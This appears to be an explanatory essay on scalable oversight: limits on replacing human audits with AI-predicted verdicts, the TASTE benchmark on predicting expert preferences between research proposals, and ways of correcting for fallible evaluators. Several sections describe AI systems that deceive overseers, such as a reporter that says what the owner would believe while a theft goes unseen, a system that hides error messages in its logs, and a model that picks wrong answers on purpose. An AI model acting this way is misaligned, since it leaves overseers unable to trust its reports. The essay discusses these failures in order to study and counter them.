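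Dorner and colleagues proved that *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's work is. In that case, even with millions of predictions, 300 audits give an estimate no more precise than 600 audits would give alone.

For example, suppose the engineer would accept 90% of the programs and the predictions match her verdicts 90% of the time. If every wrong prediction rejects a program she would accept, *ρ*² is 0.44 and the 300 audits give an estimate as precise as 540 audits without predictions. If the errors are split equally between wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, *ρ*² is 0.20 and the equivalent number is about 375. Only 10% of the programs are bad, so the judge's errors are as common as the failures it is supposed to count.

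A high agreement rate therefore doesn't guarantee fewer audits. If the engineer accepts 95% of programs and a predictor rejects a random 5%, they agree on 90.5% of programs, but the predictions save no audits.

Uncorrected verdicts can even put models in the wrong order. If several models answer yes-or-no questions, and every model gets right everything the judge gets right, then the models differ only in how many of the judge's mistakes they avoid. The best model avoids the most, so it disagrees with the judge most often and receives the lowest score.

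Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on expert comparisons of chatbot answers. Yes-or-no verdicts from the judge reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead made the reduction a little larger. It then slightly exceeded a factor of two for one moderately weaker model, but not for models as strong as the judge.

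The limit applies to estimates of an average from audits chosen uniformly at random, and it assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the work. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum saving rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20. A judge could be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or when developers have plenty of data for training a specialised judge.

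Predicting an evaluator's verdict may also be easier than doing the work itself. If the engineer rejects 20% of the programs and a model mispredicts 2% of her verdicts, the maximum saving is the factor of 20. If the programs later improve and she rejects only 2% of them, the predicting model must mispredict no more than 0.2% of her verdicts to keep the same maximum. The saving shrinks as the evaluated model improves unless the predictions improve just as fast.

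### Can models predict experts' judgments of research?

Predicted verdicts would be valuable in safety research, because expert time is scarce and many proposals have no measurable result to check. Anthropic explains that human judgment has to serve as the ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer.

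They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Before discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident.

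The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The models scored from about 41% to 60%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did best.

Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and made a similar gain when scoring proposals one at a time. This suggests some ability, but the two tests use the same proposals and labels, so their results are not independent.

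A model can score above the 77% agreement between researchers, just as it can score above a human retest. If every researcher matches the group's consensus equally often and makes independent mistakes, 77% agreement implies that each matches it about 87% of the time. A model that always predicted the consensus would then match each researcher about 87% of the time.

Some of the models' errors look correctable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The sample is small, but the result suggests that poor elicitation explains part of the gap.

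The lowest-scoring model agreed with the experts about 41% of the time, less often than a coin toss would. This could easily be bad luck, since the worst of 19 guessing models would score about 40% on average. But a score below chance can also mean that the model's choices are informative but reversed. If it consistently picks ambitious proposals and the experts prefer modest ones, it might score 35%, and reversing its choices would give 65%. An evaluator can check by reversing the model's choices on new pairs. If the reversed choices score about 50%, the original result was probably luck.

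Even if the reversal works, the evaluator doesn't know why the model disagreed with the researchers. The model may have misunderstood what they value, or given its own opinion of the proposals instead of predicting theirs. It could also have chosen wrong answers deliberately, but the evaluator can't distinguish that from an honest difference in taste by the score alone.

The model's taste might be better than the experts'. In a comment on the LessWrong post about *TASTE*, a reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The researchers said in their discussions that some disagreements arose because one of them had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work.

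Models appear to have much better research taste when a benchmark measures results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate agent wrote all the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human experts with less than half the computing power (the 95% interval for its advantage is 1.15 to 4.37 times). Choosing the next experiment is a different task from judging a written proposal, so the two benchmarks are compatible, but they show why a laboratory shouldn't treat poor predictions of expert opinion as proof of poor research judgment.

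### When the evaluator would be wrong too

So far, a prediction has counted as wrong if it differs from the evaluator's verdict. But the engineer's verdicts are evidential, meaning that they are evidence of whether a program is correct and can be mistaken. A model that predicted them perfectly would still approve every program whose fault she would miss.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for people to follow, while the owners watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system might detect this even though the owners see nothing unusual. The owners therefore want to train a reporter, a component that answers questions from the system's knowledge.

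They can train it only on questions whose answers they think they know, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. One reports what the system knows about the diamond. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that. A small example shows where they differ:

| Night | What happened | What the camera shows | Audited? | Truthful reporter | Reporter that predicts the owner |
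|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Theft | Empty stand | Yes | Stolen | Stolen |
| 3 | Nothing | Diamond | No | Safe | Safe |
| 4 | Theft, picture placed over the lens | Diamond | No | Stolen | Safe |

Both reporters get full marks on the audited nights. They disagree only on night 4, which nobody audited.

Auditing night 4 would make matters worse. The owner would see a diamond in the video and conclude that it was safe. They would then mark the truthful reporter wrong and the reporter that predicts the owner's conclusion right. Training on these audits would push the truthful reporter towards saying what people believe.

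The same thing can happen with the 10,000 programs. Suppose the engineer would wrongly accept ten of them and judge the rest correctly. An audit of 300 has a 74% chance of including none of the ten, in which case a truthful model and one that predicts her verdicts both score perfectly. If the audit includes any of the ten, the truthful model scores worse, so it can never outscore the other model, however many audits of this kind are run.

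Training could still produce a model that tells the truth instead of predicting people. Which one emerges may depend on which is easier to learn. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalising reporters that need a lot of computation, since simulating a person's reasoning might take more work than reporting a known fact. But they also described situations in which simulating the person would take less computation. The laboratory can't tell from the audit scores which kind of model it has.

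### Giving the evaluator more information

The most direct reply is to give the evaluator better information. The owner can open the vault and touch the diamond, and the engineer can run a program for a week instead of reading it for ten minutes. The model then has to predict what the evaluator would conclude after investigating, and it loses points if it predicts only a first impression that the investigation changes.

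For this to work, the investigation has to expose the hidden fault, and the audits have to include enough cases where it does. Thorough audits also take longer. If each takes ten times as long, only 30 can be done in the time needed for 300 ordinary ones. Finding no disagreements in 30 audits puts the disagreement rate below about 10%, compared with 1% for 300. A less time-consuming compromise is to repeat a few ordinary audits more thoroughly. Van Nostrand spent three extra hours on each of two randomly chosen claims, partly to check that her conclusions were reliable.

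Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that a reporter can also learn to predict the better-informed evaluator. It will be right about everything she can discover and wrong about whatever would still fool her after she investigates. Better information therefore helps by reducing the number of cases where the two reporters differ, but it may not eliminate them.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

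In their 2024 paper *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Leon Lang and colleagues accept that evaluators make mistakes and try to correct for them. They study evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did, such as a log in which the system has hidden the error messages. If developers know how an evaluator forms beliefs from the log, they may be able to infer what she values, even though she was wrong about what happened.

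Suppose the engineer rates programs from 0 to 10 after reading only their logs. She believes that a program with a tidy log has an 80% chance of working, and one with a messy log has a 20% chance. She gives tidy logs an average rating of 8 and messy ones a 2. If *W* is the rating she would give a program that she knew worked, and *B* the rating for one that she knew was broken, then

0.8*W* + 0.2*B* = 8

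0.2*W* + 0.8*B* = 2

The solution is *W* = 10 and *B* = 0. A system that detects that a program is broken should therefore give it 0, even if the engineer would have given it an 8 because of its tidy log.

Developers need an accurate account of her beliefs to do this calculation. If they wrongly assume that she trusts the logs completely, they will conclude that she would give a working program an 8 and a broken one a 2. Her beliefs also have to vary between cases. If she thought every program had a 50% chance of working, whatever its log showed, both equations would have the same left-hand side, and developers couldn't work out *W* and *B* separately.

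Lang and Forré (2025) loosen the first requirement in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Developers would need only a set of possible models of the evaluator's beliefs that is broad enough to account for her feedback, rather than one exact model. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might provide such a set, but the proposal is preliminary. Even if it works, recovering the engineer's values doesn't by itself make the system report that the program is broken, because the system must also use its information about the program.

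### Asking for two answers

A laboratory can also ask the model to predict the evaluator's conclusion and, separately, to give its own. If it asks only for the prediction, a model that expects the engineer to miss a fault gets no reward for mentioning it. When asked for both, the model can report a 95% chance that she will accept the program and a 10% chance that the program works.

Part 1 of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* proposes giving extra weight to the opinions of human forecasters who predict an evaluator accurately but still disagree with her. Such forecasters evidently understand her reasoning and may know something she doesn't.

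These disagreements could make audits much more efficient. Suppose the engineer would wrongly accept ten of the 10,000 programs, and the model's own answer differs from its prediction of her verdict on 100 programs, including eight of those ten. If she reviewed those 100, she would see all eight. If she reviewed 100 programs at random, she would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten. The laboratory should still keep the random audits, because a model whose two answers never differ may be giving its prediction of her verdict as its own answer.

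The second answer, the model's own, is useful only if the model has a reason to give it honestly. Scoring the model's predictions of the engineer's verdicts doesn't give it one, because those predictions would score just as well if its own answers were false. The laboratory can also score the model's own answers on programs whose faults are discovered later, for example after months of use, as long as the model can't tell in advance which programs those will be.

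The engineer also needs a way to confirm what the model reports. If she reviews a flagged program with the same ten minutes and the same log, she will probably miss the fault again. If she relies on how convincing the model's explanation sounds, she could abandon a correct verdict. The model should supply something she can test, such as an input it predicts will make the program fail.
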